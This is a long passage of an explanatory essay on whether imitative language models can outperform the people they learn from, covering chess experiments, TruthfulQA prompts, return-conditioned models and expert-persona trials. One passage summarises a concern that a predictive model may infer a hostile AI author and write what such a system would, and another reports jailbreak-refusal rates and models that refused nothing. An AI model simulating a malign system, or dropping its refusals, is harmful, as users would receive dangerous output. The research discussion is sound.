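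Nobody has such a list for a model trained on much of the web. Its tasks aren't labeled, and the sorting experiments suggest that its components may be operations that combine into tasks no document contains. A request to explain a tax rule as a dialogue between two medieval monks may be a new task or a combination of three familiar ones. The web also contains many computer programs, worked calculations, and instructions followed by their results. A model that learned to follow instructions in general would partly resemble the program-executing Transformer, and a clear enough description could enable it to do many unseen tasks. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to tell what counts as substantially new for models capable of sophisticated algorithmic prediction.

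This makes the claim that prompts only elicit existing skills easy to defend but hard to test. If a prompt succeeds, a defender can always say the model already had the skill, and if it fails, that the skill was missing. Avoiding this circular reasoning requires independent evidence that the training data lacked the task, which is why experiments on language models use invented rules and languages with hardly any written record.

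## Can a model that only imitates outperform the people it imitates?

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that faithfully imitates people cannot outperform the best of them, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. The proof assumes that the model gives each answer exactly as often as the people did, and that it copies the same mix of people for every question. In practice, models often meet neither condition.

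### Picking the most common answer

Once a language model has assigned its probabilities, a separate step picks the next token. Temperature, written $\tau$, is a setting of that step. The software raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$p_\tau(y|x)=\frac{p(y|x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'}p(y'|x)^{1/\tau}}.$$

At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned. Lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens, and near zero the model always picks the likeliest one, which researchers call greedy decoding. (The formula in the theory of Zhang and colleagues differs slightly, but has the same limit.)

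Take two invented chess positions. In one, 60% of players find the right move and the others scatter evenly over four bad moves. In the other, 30% find the right move, 60% fall into the same trap and 10% play something else. An ideal imitator then finds the right move this often:

| Temperature | Scattered errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 6% |
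| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Low temperature works like a vote. It removes errors that people make independently, but reinforces an error that is more common than the right move. The right move can win with 20% of the vote if no wrong move gets more than 5%. If all players solve the same 60% of positions and make the same mistakes in the rest, lowering the temperature gains nothing.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model sampled at a sufficiently low temperature outperforms the best of the people it imitates if and only if it would also do so by always picking the likeliest answer. This can happen even when the model imitates only one person. If a player chooses the best move 70% of the time and a random legal move otherwise, a model that imitates that player but always picks the likeliest move plays perfectly.

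A model can also outperform Ann, Boris and Chen, the three players in the earlier example, by taking a vote among their moves. Suppose they err independently and no two of them ever choose the same wrong move. A model that plays their most common choice, breaking ties at random, finds the best move in 67% of positions, compared with 53% for the faithful imitator and 60% for Chen. Following the right specialist in each phase does better still, at 77%, because when only the specialist finds the best move, the vote is a three-way tie and the model picks that move only a third of the time.

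The essay *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* puts the upper limit of a language model's ability at the wisdom of the crowd, which is higher than the ability of the crowd's typical member. It illustrates this with 787 guesses of an ox's weight, which Francis Galton collected at a fair in 1906. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

Crowds of models have the same strengths and weaknesses. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) combined the forecasts of 15 language models on 254 questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. A learned weighting of the forecasts was more accurate than any individual model. But the models were substantially less accurate than the markets, even compared with market prices from before each model's training data ended. Weighting can't remove an error that all 15 models make, and models that learned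 from much the same text presumably share many errors.

A language model that picks the most likely token at each step can also miss the most common answer. Suppose 40% of players would make a certain queen move, and the other 60% are split evenly among three knight moves. The queen move is the most common, but a model that writes moves one character at a time would start with N, the symbol for a knight, because 60% of players would move a knight. It would then end up with a move that only 20% of players favour. One way around this is to sample several answers to the same question and take the most common one.

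### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues started from about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained three models, called ChessFormers, each with 50 million parameters. One learned only from players rated up to 1000, one from players up to 1300 and one from players up to 1500, which is about the average rating on Lichess. The models learned to predict the text of a game character by character, without seeing a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

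Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a chess engine, with ratings of roughly 1550, 1840 and 2140. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. The researchers tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5, and models exceeded their rating caps only at low temperatures. At 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, though the paper elsewhere puts the first nearer 1450. On the usual rating scale, a model rated 450 points above the best player it learned from should score about 93% against that player, counting a draw as half a win. The model with the 1500 cap didn't exceed its cap at any temperature.

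The researchers analyzed the weakest model's games against the lowest level of Stockfish. They used Stockfish to compare the moves the model played at a temperature of 0.001 with moves it might have played in the same positions at higher temperatures.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Stockfish's first choice | Among its top three | Among its top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
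| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

The average gain was about two percentage points, but it varied widely between positions. Most moves gained little and a few gained more than five points, as one would expect if the main benefit is avoiding occasional blunders. The model became steadier but was still not a strong player. Even at the lowest temperature, it chose Stockfish's top move less than a third of the time.

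Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity in the data. In positions common enough to compare, players in the 1000 group chose the most varied moves, and players in the 1500 group the least varied. In their view, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with random lapses, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one with random lapses. This evidence is thin because it comes from only three data sets and leaves out most of the middlegame, where nearly every position is unique.

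All three models ended up near 1500, but a later experiment suggests that their small size wasn't what limited them. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) matched a larger chess model against the ChessFormer with the 1500 cap and against Chess-GPT, which is the same size as ChessFormer and also reads games as characters. The larger model was 363 rating points better than ChessFormer but only 166 better than Chess-GPT. A network of this size can therefore play about 200 points better than ChessFormer did, though differences in training other than the diversity of the games might explain the gap.

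Maia 1, a chess network that imitates players rated between 1100 and 1200, plays at about 1500, and Zhang and colleagues say this inspired their study. The evidence from language is weaker. They found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions, but they compared the models with themselves at higher temperatures, not with the people who wrote their training data.

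The experiment also departs from the theory, in which every player votes on every position. Most positions after about move 15 have occurred only once, so the model must estimate from similar games what other players would have done. The experiment's success therefore depends on this generalisation as well as on the vote.

Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. The essay *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* uses this to support the view that such models are a way to extract diverse human knowledge and make it more useful, rather than independent reasoners. That is a fair reading of the chess result, but a model can also outperform its sources by means other than voting.

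### Following the right source

The proof's other assumption, that the model copies everyone in the same proportions on every question, fails when people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test split evenly between the fields, each scores 60%. If they write equal amounts about both fields, a faithful imitator also scores 60%. If each writes 90% of the text about their own field and 10% of the text about the other's, the imitator scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%, sampling at a temperature of 1 and without a vote.

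Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. For two sources $a$ and $b$, they prove that it can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a|x)-g(b|x))\big]>0.$$

Here $r_x(f_a)$ is the expected score of source $a$ on question $x$, and $g$ is the weight of each source, as before. This means that whoever writes more about a subject must also tend to be better at it. For the lawyer and the cryptographer, the expression equals 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. It would be negative if each wrote mostly about the other's field.

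To test selection and voting, Abreu and colleagues built a network of roughly 54,500 facts about 25,000 invented entities, so that the facts could not already be in any model's training data. They gave simulated experts partly false versions of these facts and had them write paragraphs with sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss." Then they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on the paragraphs and prompted it to complete the true facts.

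In the test of voting, called skill denoising, each expert had 20% of the facts right and made random errors on the rest. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of queries correctly with greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

For skill selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave experts different specialities. Even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, the model was almost perfectly accurate, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about their own areas. Accuracy fell as experts wrote more about things they didn't know.

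### Combining what two people know

Voting and selection both work only if someone in the data has the answer. Abreu and colleagues also tested what they call skill generalisation, which is success on questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert knows who the screenwriter of Glyndor Aetheralis is, another knows who won which award, and the question is which award the screenwriter received.

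A version of Llama with a billion parameters was trained on paragraphs of single facts and on 80,000 two-step questions that a single expert could answer. It recalled the single facts almost perfectly. On questions that needed facts from two experts, it answered 34% correctly, compared with about 20% for always guessing the most common answer of the right type. Rewording the paragraphs in more varied ways raised this to 37%. When the model wrote down the intermediate name before the final answer, its accuracy passed 60%. Writing out intermediate steps like this is called chain of thought, and it helps here because it splits the question into two, each of which some expert could have answered.

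The 34% is lower than the paper's theory might suggest. Abreu and colleagues argue that a learner that prefers simple solutions should learn to join facts once the combined examples outnumber the single facts, because storing the single facts then takes less room than storing every combination. There were 80,000 combined examples and 54,500 facts. Unless joining facts is itself hard to learn, the model should have learned to do it, but it failed on about two thirds of the new questions. So a model can have all the necessary knowledge and still often fail to combine it.

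### When imitators win and when they lose

A simple linear model by Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, shows why combining knowledge differs from voting. A question is a list of features, each +1 or −1, and its answer is

$$a=q_1w_1+q_2w_2+\cdots+q_pw_p,$$

where the weights $w$ are unknown facts about the world. People learn the answers to some questions and use them to estimate the weights. The computer never sees the world, only the questions and answers that people write down.

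Suppose three switches with weights of 5, 2 and 1 control the reading on a dial. Each switch adds its weight when up and subtracts it when down. Dora has seen a reading of 8 with all the switches up and 4 with only the second down. Emil has also seen the 8, and a reading of 6 with only the third down. What is the reading with both the second and third down?

Dora knows the second weight is 2 but only that the other two add up to 6. If she splits the 6 evenly, she predicts −2. Emil, in the same way, predicts −1. A computer with both records can calculate 4 + 6 − 8 = 2, which is correct. Neither a vote between Dora and Emil nor the average of their guesses, −1.5, would give that answer. Cunningham calls this route interpolation. For this kind of question, at least, it lets the computer outperform everyone it learned from, even when their guesses are combined.

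The advantage disappears if Dora and Emil also write down their guesses for every other setting of the switches. Cunningham conjectures that the computer would then learn the average of their estimated weights. It would answer −1.5 to the new question, and 2.5 for the setting that Dora has seen produce a reading of 4. An imitator also does worse than a person who keeps some observations private. Cunningham concludes that language models work so well only because people tend to write about what they know. Astrology is an exception, since the people who write most about it aren't reliable guides to what the planets do.

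Models might also beat people by finding patterns that people have missed, and the wording of the prompt could matter here. Suppose the training data contain many astronomical observations with a regularity that no astronomer has noticed. Cunningham expects a model to answer the question "where will Venus be on June the 16th?" as a human would, mistakes included, but to use the true pattern when it continues the words "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". Such a sentence reports what an astronomer saw in the sky, and the model has to work out what that was. In 2023, Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model beating people in this way.

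A fifth way for a model to outperform the people it imitates is to use their tacit knowledge. People can often recognise a persuasive text or an attractive picture without being able to make one. A model that learns their judgments can search for outputs they would rate highly, which is the idea behind reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### Does pooled knowledge already exceed any one person's?

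A large language model has been trained on more of Wikipedia, and on code in more programming languages, than any person has read. In a forum dispute, one participant argued that this alone puts such models beyond any individual. A single prompt may produce an imitation of one kind of person, but someone who tries many prompts can get more out of the model than any one person knows. To deny this, a sceptic would have to claim that no prompt or further training could ever make the model show more knowledge than one person could have.

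Another participant replied that the sceptic can make the much weaker claim that no single prompt brings out all the knowledge at once. Some of it might appear only when the prompt sounds as if an American gun-rights activist wrote it.

The first participant is right about breadth. On a test that covers law, medicine and twenty programming languages, a model that is competent at all of them will score higher than any specialist, and this satisfies the definition of transcendence. But this doesn't mean that the model beats the lawyer at law, or that it can combine its legal and medical knowledge.

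Whether an imitator can outperform the people it imitates depends partly on how it stores what it has learned. *What kinds of algorithms do multi human imitators learn*, which Joar Skalse co-wrote, lists several possibilities. The model might contain something like a separate imitation of each type of person and use the prompt to choose between them. Unfamiliar prompts would then produce blends of people, and even fine-tuning could do little to take the model beyond those blends. Or the model might have one shared body of knowledge and work out what a given writer would know and say. Fine-tuning could then make it write as someone who knows everything. The paper describes these ideas as speculation that took less than an hour.

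The experiments by Abreu and colleagues fit the idea of a shared store somewhat better, because one plain style of query was enough to retrieve facts from all the experts. But this is a weak test. All the experts wrote in the same style, so training did little to push the model to store each expert's knowledge separately. Web text, by contrast, is full of cues about who is writing.

### What a prompt can add

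None of ChessFormer's gains came from a prompt. The model received the same kind of input at every temperature, the record of the game so far, and the temperature changed only how the next character was picked. The gains required a low temperature and varied errors in the training data. Users can't always choose the temperature. In *Debate, Not Voting* (2026), a study of systems that read chemical structures from images, the researchers requested a temperature of 0, but they couldn't apply that setting to Claude Opus 4.8 through the interface they used, so the model ran at the provider's default.

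Skill selection depends on the prompt, but mainly on its subject. Lawyers write more about contracts than other people do, so the gain on a question about contracts comes from the training data, however the user phrases the question.

Prompts can help most with combining knowledge. Abreu and colleagues trained their model to write the intermediate name, but users of an ordinary chatbot can ask for the steps. If the model then answers a question that nobody in its data could have answered, and fails without the request, the prompt has helped it go beyond what the people it learned from could do. The facts and the ability to follow the request still came from the training data. A prompt like the one about Venus could also bring out a pattern that people had missed, if the model had already learned it in training.

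Asking a model for better performance may work if its training data link such requests to performance. Zhang and colleagues mention Decision Transformer, a model that learns from recorded behaviour labelled with the score it earned, and can sometimes beat the best recorded score when the prompt asks for a higher one. Badanin's chess model was trained on written descriptions of playing styles, with no comparable labels. When the prompt was "castle queenside and storm the enemy king with your pawns", 97% of its castling was queenside. But prompts asking for strong play didn't make it stronger, and even "play badly on purpose" didn't make it measurably weaker, because all the descriptions in its training data came from games by strong players.

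## Does asking for expert or truthful answers produce them?

The simplest way to seek better work than the average of the training data is to ask for it. A prompt can describe its author as a leading expert, or say that what follows is true. On the Bayesian account, such words help only if they are more common in good text than in bad. Some words are linked to quality in web text, unlike in the training data of Badanin's chess model, but words that claim expertise or truth can be more common in bad text.

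### Questions that people get wrong

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested language models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a superstition or misconception. For example, many people have written that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, although it only produces broken glass. Lin and colleagues call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is very probable in the training distribution. GPT-3, then a leading OpenAI model, made a different kind of mistake when it gave 1241 × 123 as 14812 (the product is 152,643). Learning the same data more thoroughly would help with such arithmetic errors but would make imitative falsehoods more likely.

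The researchers counted an answer as true if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" scored as true. They therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative. A human participant gave true answers to 94% of the questions, and answers that were both true and informative to 87%. Four sizes of GPT-3 did far worse:

| Parameters | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 14.2% |
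| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% |

Larger models gave fewer true answers. The last column doesn't fall in the same way, so much of the drop came from larger models giving definite answers where smaller ones had said nothing useful. The low scores are also partly due to question selection, because Lin and colleagues produced 437 of the questions by discarding any that the largest model consistently got right. But another family of models that wasn't used in that selection showed the same trend. When the researchers changed a few words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. For example, GPT-3 wrongly said that fortune cookies came from China, but correctly said that chocolate chip cookies came from the United States.

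All these answers came from greedy decoding, which doesn't prevent errors that many people share. If the superstition is the most common answer in the data, greedy decoding will produce it.

### Professor Smith

Lin and colleagues also gave the largest GPT-3 several prompts. The "helpful" one introduces a Professor Smith, who has been told to read each question literally, research it carefully, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. It then gives the six trivia questions and answers that make up the default prompt. The "harmful" prompt contains answers by a conspiracy theorist. None of the prompts includes questions from the test.

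| Prompt | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 94.0% | 23.4% |
| Six trivia questions (the default) | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| Blog post | 35.7% | 86.9% | 24.0% |
| Casual online chat | 47.5% | 75.0% | 23.3% |
| Professor Smith | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) considers two explanations for the poor default score. Models trained on a mix of true and false answers may never learn to tell them apart, and so can only sample from the mix. Or they may learn the difference, and favour true answers when the context suggests an author who wants to inform. Andreas takes the professor's success as support for the second explanation. On this view, a good prompt identifies, as precisely as possible, the author whose beliefs and aims the model should simulate.

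A small experiment shows how this could work. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia in which a third of the authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another, and the rest believe both, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one unnamed author. After training on 10,000 such articles, a small network produced articles that mostly matched one type of author or another, in roughly equal numbers. Halfway through an article, the network's internal state predicted the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas fixed the network's starting state to the average for the first type, it wrote as that type 89% of the time. So a model can learn which type of author it is imitating without anyone labelling the authors. If the first type's beliefs are true, this method can produce true articles from an unreliable encyclopedia, but choosing a type won't remove all the falsehoods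 if every type believes some.

Andreas reports that roughly 38% of answers were true without the professor prompt, but Lin and colleagues report 20.4% for the default prompt, which makes the gain 37.7 percentage points. About 34 of those points came from true but uninformative answers. Answers that were both true and informative rose by only 3.2 points, and GPT-3 gave more of them with no prompt at all than with the professor prompt.

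Still, the model did better than if it had withheld a random third or so of its default answers. That would have left about 12% of all its answers both true and informative, but the actual figure was 21.4%. Among informative answers, the share that were true rose from 19% to 34%, which fits Andreas's view that the model could partly tell truth from falsehood. Since the default prompt contains the same six questions, the description of the professor and the instructions must have caused the rise. But with the casual chat, in which one user thanks another and asks one more question, 31% of the informative answers were true, even though the chat mentions neither expertise nor truth. So a prompt didn't have to describe a truthful author to make GPT-3 more truthful than the default did.

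The conspiracy theorist prompt had a clearer effect, reducing the share of answers that were both true and informative from 18.2% to 10.9%. It seems to have been easier to prompt the model to imitate a worse author than a better one.

Askell and colleagues wrote the 14 conversations in their prompt before TruthfulQA existed. Distilling that prompt into their models slightly improved the largest models' scores on a multiple-choice version of the test. They report in a footnote, without giving a figure, that using examples from TruthfulQA as the prompt helped "much more than our prompt", and conclude that imitative falsehoods are not a hard alignment problem by themselves. A plausible reason is that a few examples show that the popular answer is usually wrong, whereas a polite and humble assistant could easily believe that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues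 had warned that prompting with examples from the test would probably make a model look more truthful than it is on real tasks.

Either way, the training data contained the correct answers, many of which Lin and colleagues took from Wikipedia. A prompt that makes a model prefer Wikipedia to folklore makes its answers better than the most common ones in its data, but still worse than the best ones.

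### Asking for a high score

Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied a cleaner version of the same request, in which quality is a recorded number. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a Transformer on recordings of video games and simulated robots. Each step of a recording lists the total reward still to come, the situation and the action taken. After training, the user enters a desired total, and the model predicts the action that goes with it. The software then subtracts the reward earned from that total and runs the model again for the next step. Chen and colleagues compare the desired total to a prompt that selects a level of skill.

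The results depended on the range of skill in the recordings. One set came from a single, moderately skilled controller for each of three simulated robots. On a scale where an expert scores 100, plain imitation averaged 61.4 on these recordings, and so did the model that received a target score. Another set contained everything a learning system had done while reaching that moderate level, including its poor early attempts. Here plain imitation averaged 22.9 and the model with a target averaged 62.0. With a target, the model performed roughly as well as the better recordings, although results varied a good deal among the three robots.

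Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a model does with unlimited data. Let $\beta(a|s)$ be how often the recordings choose action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $g$ be the requested score. The model then chooses $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a|s,g)=\beta(a|s)\,\frac{P(g|s,a)}{P(g|s)}.$$

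A model prompted with a score takes each action's probability in the training data and multiplies it by how likely that action was to be followed by the requested score, relative to the average. This is Bayes' rule again, with the score as the prompt.

The rule can favor the action with the lower average reward. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 5, while action B gives 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Each action appears in half of the recordings. Only B is followed by a 10, so a request for 10 gives A a probability of 0.5 × 0/0.05 = 0 and B a probability of 0.5 × 0.1/0.05 = 1. The model always picks B, whose average reward is 1.

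| Request | Chance of choosing A | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain imitation) | 50% | 3.0 |
| Exactly 10 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Exactly 5 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 5 or more | 91% | 4.6 |

Asking for 10, the most ambitious request, gives the worst result, even worse than imitating everyone. The model correctly reproduces what people were doing when they got 10, which was gambling. If the request is for 7, the formula divides zero by zero, because neither action ever yields 7. What a real network does then depends on how it generalises.

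*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from its own gambling example. It shows that such models can reliably achieve only goals that don't depend on chance, however much data they have. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the method finds the best course of action if outcomes are nearly certain, the requested score occurs in the data, and the user knows which score to request. They also find that the method generally can't join the good half of one recording to the good half of another.

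Sometimes no request gets the best available results. In another of their examples, the score is either 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the better action is rare. Say the better action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the recordings, while the other succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the remaining 90%. Successes with each action then make up 9% of all recordings, so a model asked for success picks each action half the time. This raises the success rate from 18% to 50%, but always choosing the better action would raise it to 90%. Similarly, an excellent method that few people use gets little weight, even when the prompt asks for exactly the results that method produces.

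But *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that conditioning exactly on success never lowers the success rate. For a single choice, the relative gain is (σ/μ)², where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the actions' success rates. If two actions appear equally often in the data and succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, the rate rises only from 50% to 50.005%. The result applies to A and B if a payment of 5 out of a possible 10 counts as a success with probability one half. The actions then succeed 50% and 10% of the time, so the mean is 30%, the standard deviation is 20%, and the relative gain is (20/30)², or 44%. That raises the average payment from 3 to about 4.3.

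Asking for something other than success itself, such as a score above some threshold, can hurt performance. In Russo's example with 100 actions, one reliably scores about 0.9, while the others average 0.5 but vary between extremes. Moderately high thresholds help a lot, because the reliable action clears them and the others often don't. Beyond a certain point, raising the threshold favors the volatile actions, and performance drops below that of plain imitation.

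### When the score is only a claim

Most documents have no score attached, only claims about themselves, and a prompt can refer only to those claims. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) make this point about any model that predicts data, comparing the process that collects training text to a camera pointed at the world. A user can condition the model on what the camera shows, but not on the facts behind it. Even an article's web address is just another observation, which someone could have faked. A model prompted with "The following proof is correct" therefore predicts text that would follow those words, whether or not the proof is correct.

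The effect of putting a claim of quality in a prompt depends on which writers make that claim. Suppose there are 10,000 essays on a medical question, of which 100 are excellent. If 1% of the excellent essays and 4% of the others contain the phrase "the definitive account", the phrase picks out 1 excellent essay and 396 others. A prompt with this phrase therefore cuts the share of excellent essays from 1% to about 0.25%. Suppose also that half of the excellent essays and 2% of the others carry the heading of a certain journal. The heading picks out 50 excellent essays and 198 others, which raises the share to about 20%. The heading works much better, even though it makes no claim about quality, because it is far more common on excellent essays than on the others.

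Suppose next that someone asks for an essay better than any of the 10,000. The prompt can't select such an essay because none exists, but it can select essays that are presented as better than all others. Cranks and advertisers write these, and so do novelists when a character makes a great discovery. Such essays correspond to action B, except that B occasionally yields 10. The prompt will probably produce text that only looks like a breakthrough.

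A network trained on poor, fair and good work might generalise to better work than it has seen, as Decision Transformer sometimes does. To do so, it needs a scale that means the same thing throughout its data, such as a game score. The label "world-class" doesn't have one consistent meaning, since people use it in promotional brochures as well as for very good work.

Hubinger and colleagues are more hopeful about future models, which they imagine as accurate predictors of the world that produces the text. They think careful conditioning may be the safest known way to get "human-level and slightly superhuman capabilities" from such models. For example, a user could condition the model on an observation of a researcher starting a project, then ask for an observation of the outcome a year later. To predict the outcome well, the model would have to work out what the researcher did in between.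 The user would gain a year of an ordinary researcher's work without having to ask for a genius. But the model has to do the equivalent of that work itself, and if it can't, it will make up a plausible outcome.

Hubinger and colleagues also see a danger that the two-action example doesn't include. The model has to infer who wrote the text, and it may infer that the author is another AI system without the user knowing. This becomes more likely the further a request goes beyond what people can do. If the model then predicts what a hostile system would write, its output may be harmful even if it is no more capable than a person. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to a person trying hard to mimic a malign superintelligence, who probably shouldn't be trusted either. They therefore recommend prompts that make the model more likely to predict human authors, which also limits how much users can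 ask for.

### Trials of expert personas

People still often begin a prompt with what researchers call an expert persona, such as "You are an experienced cardiologist". Today's models have usually been trained further after learning to predict text, so they don't simply predict what a likely author would write, as a base model would. Two trials from 2026 measured how expert personas affect such models.

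In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), Xiao, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, 1,140 open-ended questions about medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. The model answered each question without a persona, with a general expert persona, and with more detailed personas that software chose to suit the question. A second language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them. The last column below gives the results for the better of two methods of choosing a detailed persona.

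| Quality | No persona | General expert | Detailed, matched expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.052 | 4.005 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.638 | 3.823 | 3.923 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.716 | 4.550 |
| Safety | 4.693 | 4.626 | 4.809 |
| Average of all six grades | 4.390 | 4.373 | 4.382 |

The personas made the answers sound more expert but did not make them more accurate. The detailed persona increased depth by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, but reduced clarity. Answers with detailed personas were also longer, with more caveats and technical terms. A language model grader may well score these features as depth, so even that gain is uncertain. This resembles the concern raised in 2021 that a model would learn to present a facade.

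The personas helped with some requests. On requests for advice, the matched expert averaged 4.403, compared with 4.376 without a persona. It also scored higher in medicine and psychology, where a good answer is cautious and explains the risks clearly. On requests for an explanation, it scored lower, at 4.319 compared with 4.435.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, also used tests with fixed answers. They tried 12 personas on six models, including small ones from the Qwen and Mistral families. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. When asked for the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, a Mistral model correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but with a mathematics expert persona it added 3 and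 6 to get nine outcomes. Hu and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation that the persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts.

On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that a language model marks out of ten, expert personas raised the marks for extracting information from a text by 0.65, for science and engineering by 0.60 and for reasoning by 0.40. They lowered the marks for coding by 0.65, for the humanities by 0.20 and for mathematics by 0.10. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain in science to a more structured layout, which the marking model gave higher marks, and say that the persona added no new facts. They also cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues that found no reliable benefit across 162 roles.

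The largest improvement was in refusing harmful requests, not in knowledge. A "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one test, JailbreakBench, from 53.2% to 70.9%. Developers train models to refuse such requests, so the persona strengthened behavior the models had already learned. Two models trained on worked solutions from R1, a reasoning model, had lost that behavior and refused nothing under any persona.

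Those same two models did better at reasoning, coding and science with every persona, whatever its field. An expert persona in the right subject helped hardly more than a random one. Hu and colleagues think the extra text itself led the models to reason at greater length, as they had been trained to do. If so, a better answer from a model told to act as a physicist is not evidence that the persona's expertise in physics caused the improvement.

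Both trials used fairly small models, so they don't settle how a persona affects the strongest systems of late 2026. They suggest why the Professor Smith persona would help less now. In 2021, GPT-3 could continue a question in almost anyone's voice, so naming a careful author ruled out many careless ones. A modern chat model already answers as a knowledgeable assistant by default, so telling it that it is an expert narrows its answers very little.

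## Can a prompt supply what the training data lacked?

Telling a model that it is an expert adds no information beyond what its training data could have supplied. Other prompts can supply worked examples of an unfamiliar task or the text of a reference book, or get the model to write out its reasoning, which lets it do more computation before it answers. The most informative experiments on such prompts use tasks that were almost certainly absent from the model's training data.

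### Python for a model from 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model of this kind. talkie is a 13-billion-parameter "vintage language model", which means it was trained only on old texts, in this case 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. Python appeared in 1991, so if the texts are dated correctly, any correct Python program talkie writes can't be copied from its training data.

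Levine and colleagues used HumanEval to test vintage models trained with increasing amounts of computation. They paired each one with a model of the same architecture trained on web text, which includes code. Each HumanEval problem gives the opening of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. The prompt also contained a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples.

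They scored the models by pass@100. In general, pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts has a 10% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If it succeeds in 1% of attempts, the chance is 63%. Pass@100 can therefore detect abilities that a model shows very rarely. It is a poor guide to what a user would get from a single attempt, and a user who made 100 attempts would still have to find the correct one.

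The vintage models did much worse than their twins, but improved slowly and steadily with scale. The twins didn't program well either, since the axis of the published chart ends at 25%. Every correct program from a vintage model was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small modification of a program in the prompt.

The most interesting success involved a cipher that replaces each letter with the one five places later in the alphabet, so that "cab" becomes "hfg". The prompt showed the whole encoding function and asked for the decoding function. The encoding function numbers the alphabet from 0 to 25, adds 5 to a letter's number, and takes the remainder after division by 26, so that letters near the end wrap round to the beginning. The letter y is number 24, which becomes 29 and then 3, or d. Levine and colleagues report that talkie copied this function with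 one change, from `+ 5` to `- 5`. This turns d back into y, because 3 − 5 = −2, which leaves a remainder of 24 after division by 26.

Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but copying with occasional random errors could also have produced it. The line of code contains four arithmetic operators, and the solution changes one of them. Suppose a model copies the line correctly except that, in one attempt out of 20, it replaces a random operator with one of the other three basic ones, also chosen at random. It would make the right change in about 0.4% of attempts, and at least once in 100 attempts about 34% of the time. Random errors would not explain the result if talkie made the right change in most of its attempts.

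The solution also relied on a Python convention that talkie's training data could not have included. Python gives 24 as the remainder when −2 is divided by 26, but some other languages, such as C and Java, give −2, so the same edit would fail there for the letters a to e. But the idea behind the solution was old. Julius Caesar used a cipher of this type, and many books from before 1931 must have explained that the reader decodes it by shifting the letters back. The prompt supplied the notation, which the training data lacked.

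talkie therefore did something that nobody in its data had done, and the examples in the prompt made it possible. However, the programs it wrote were hardly more sophisticated than those examples.

### How clean is the test?

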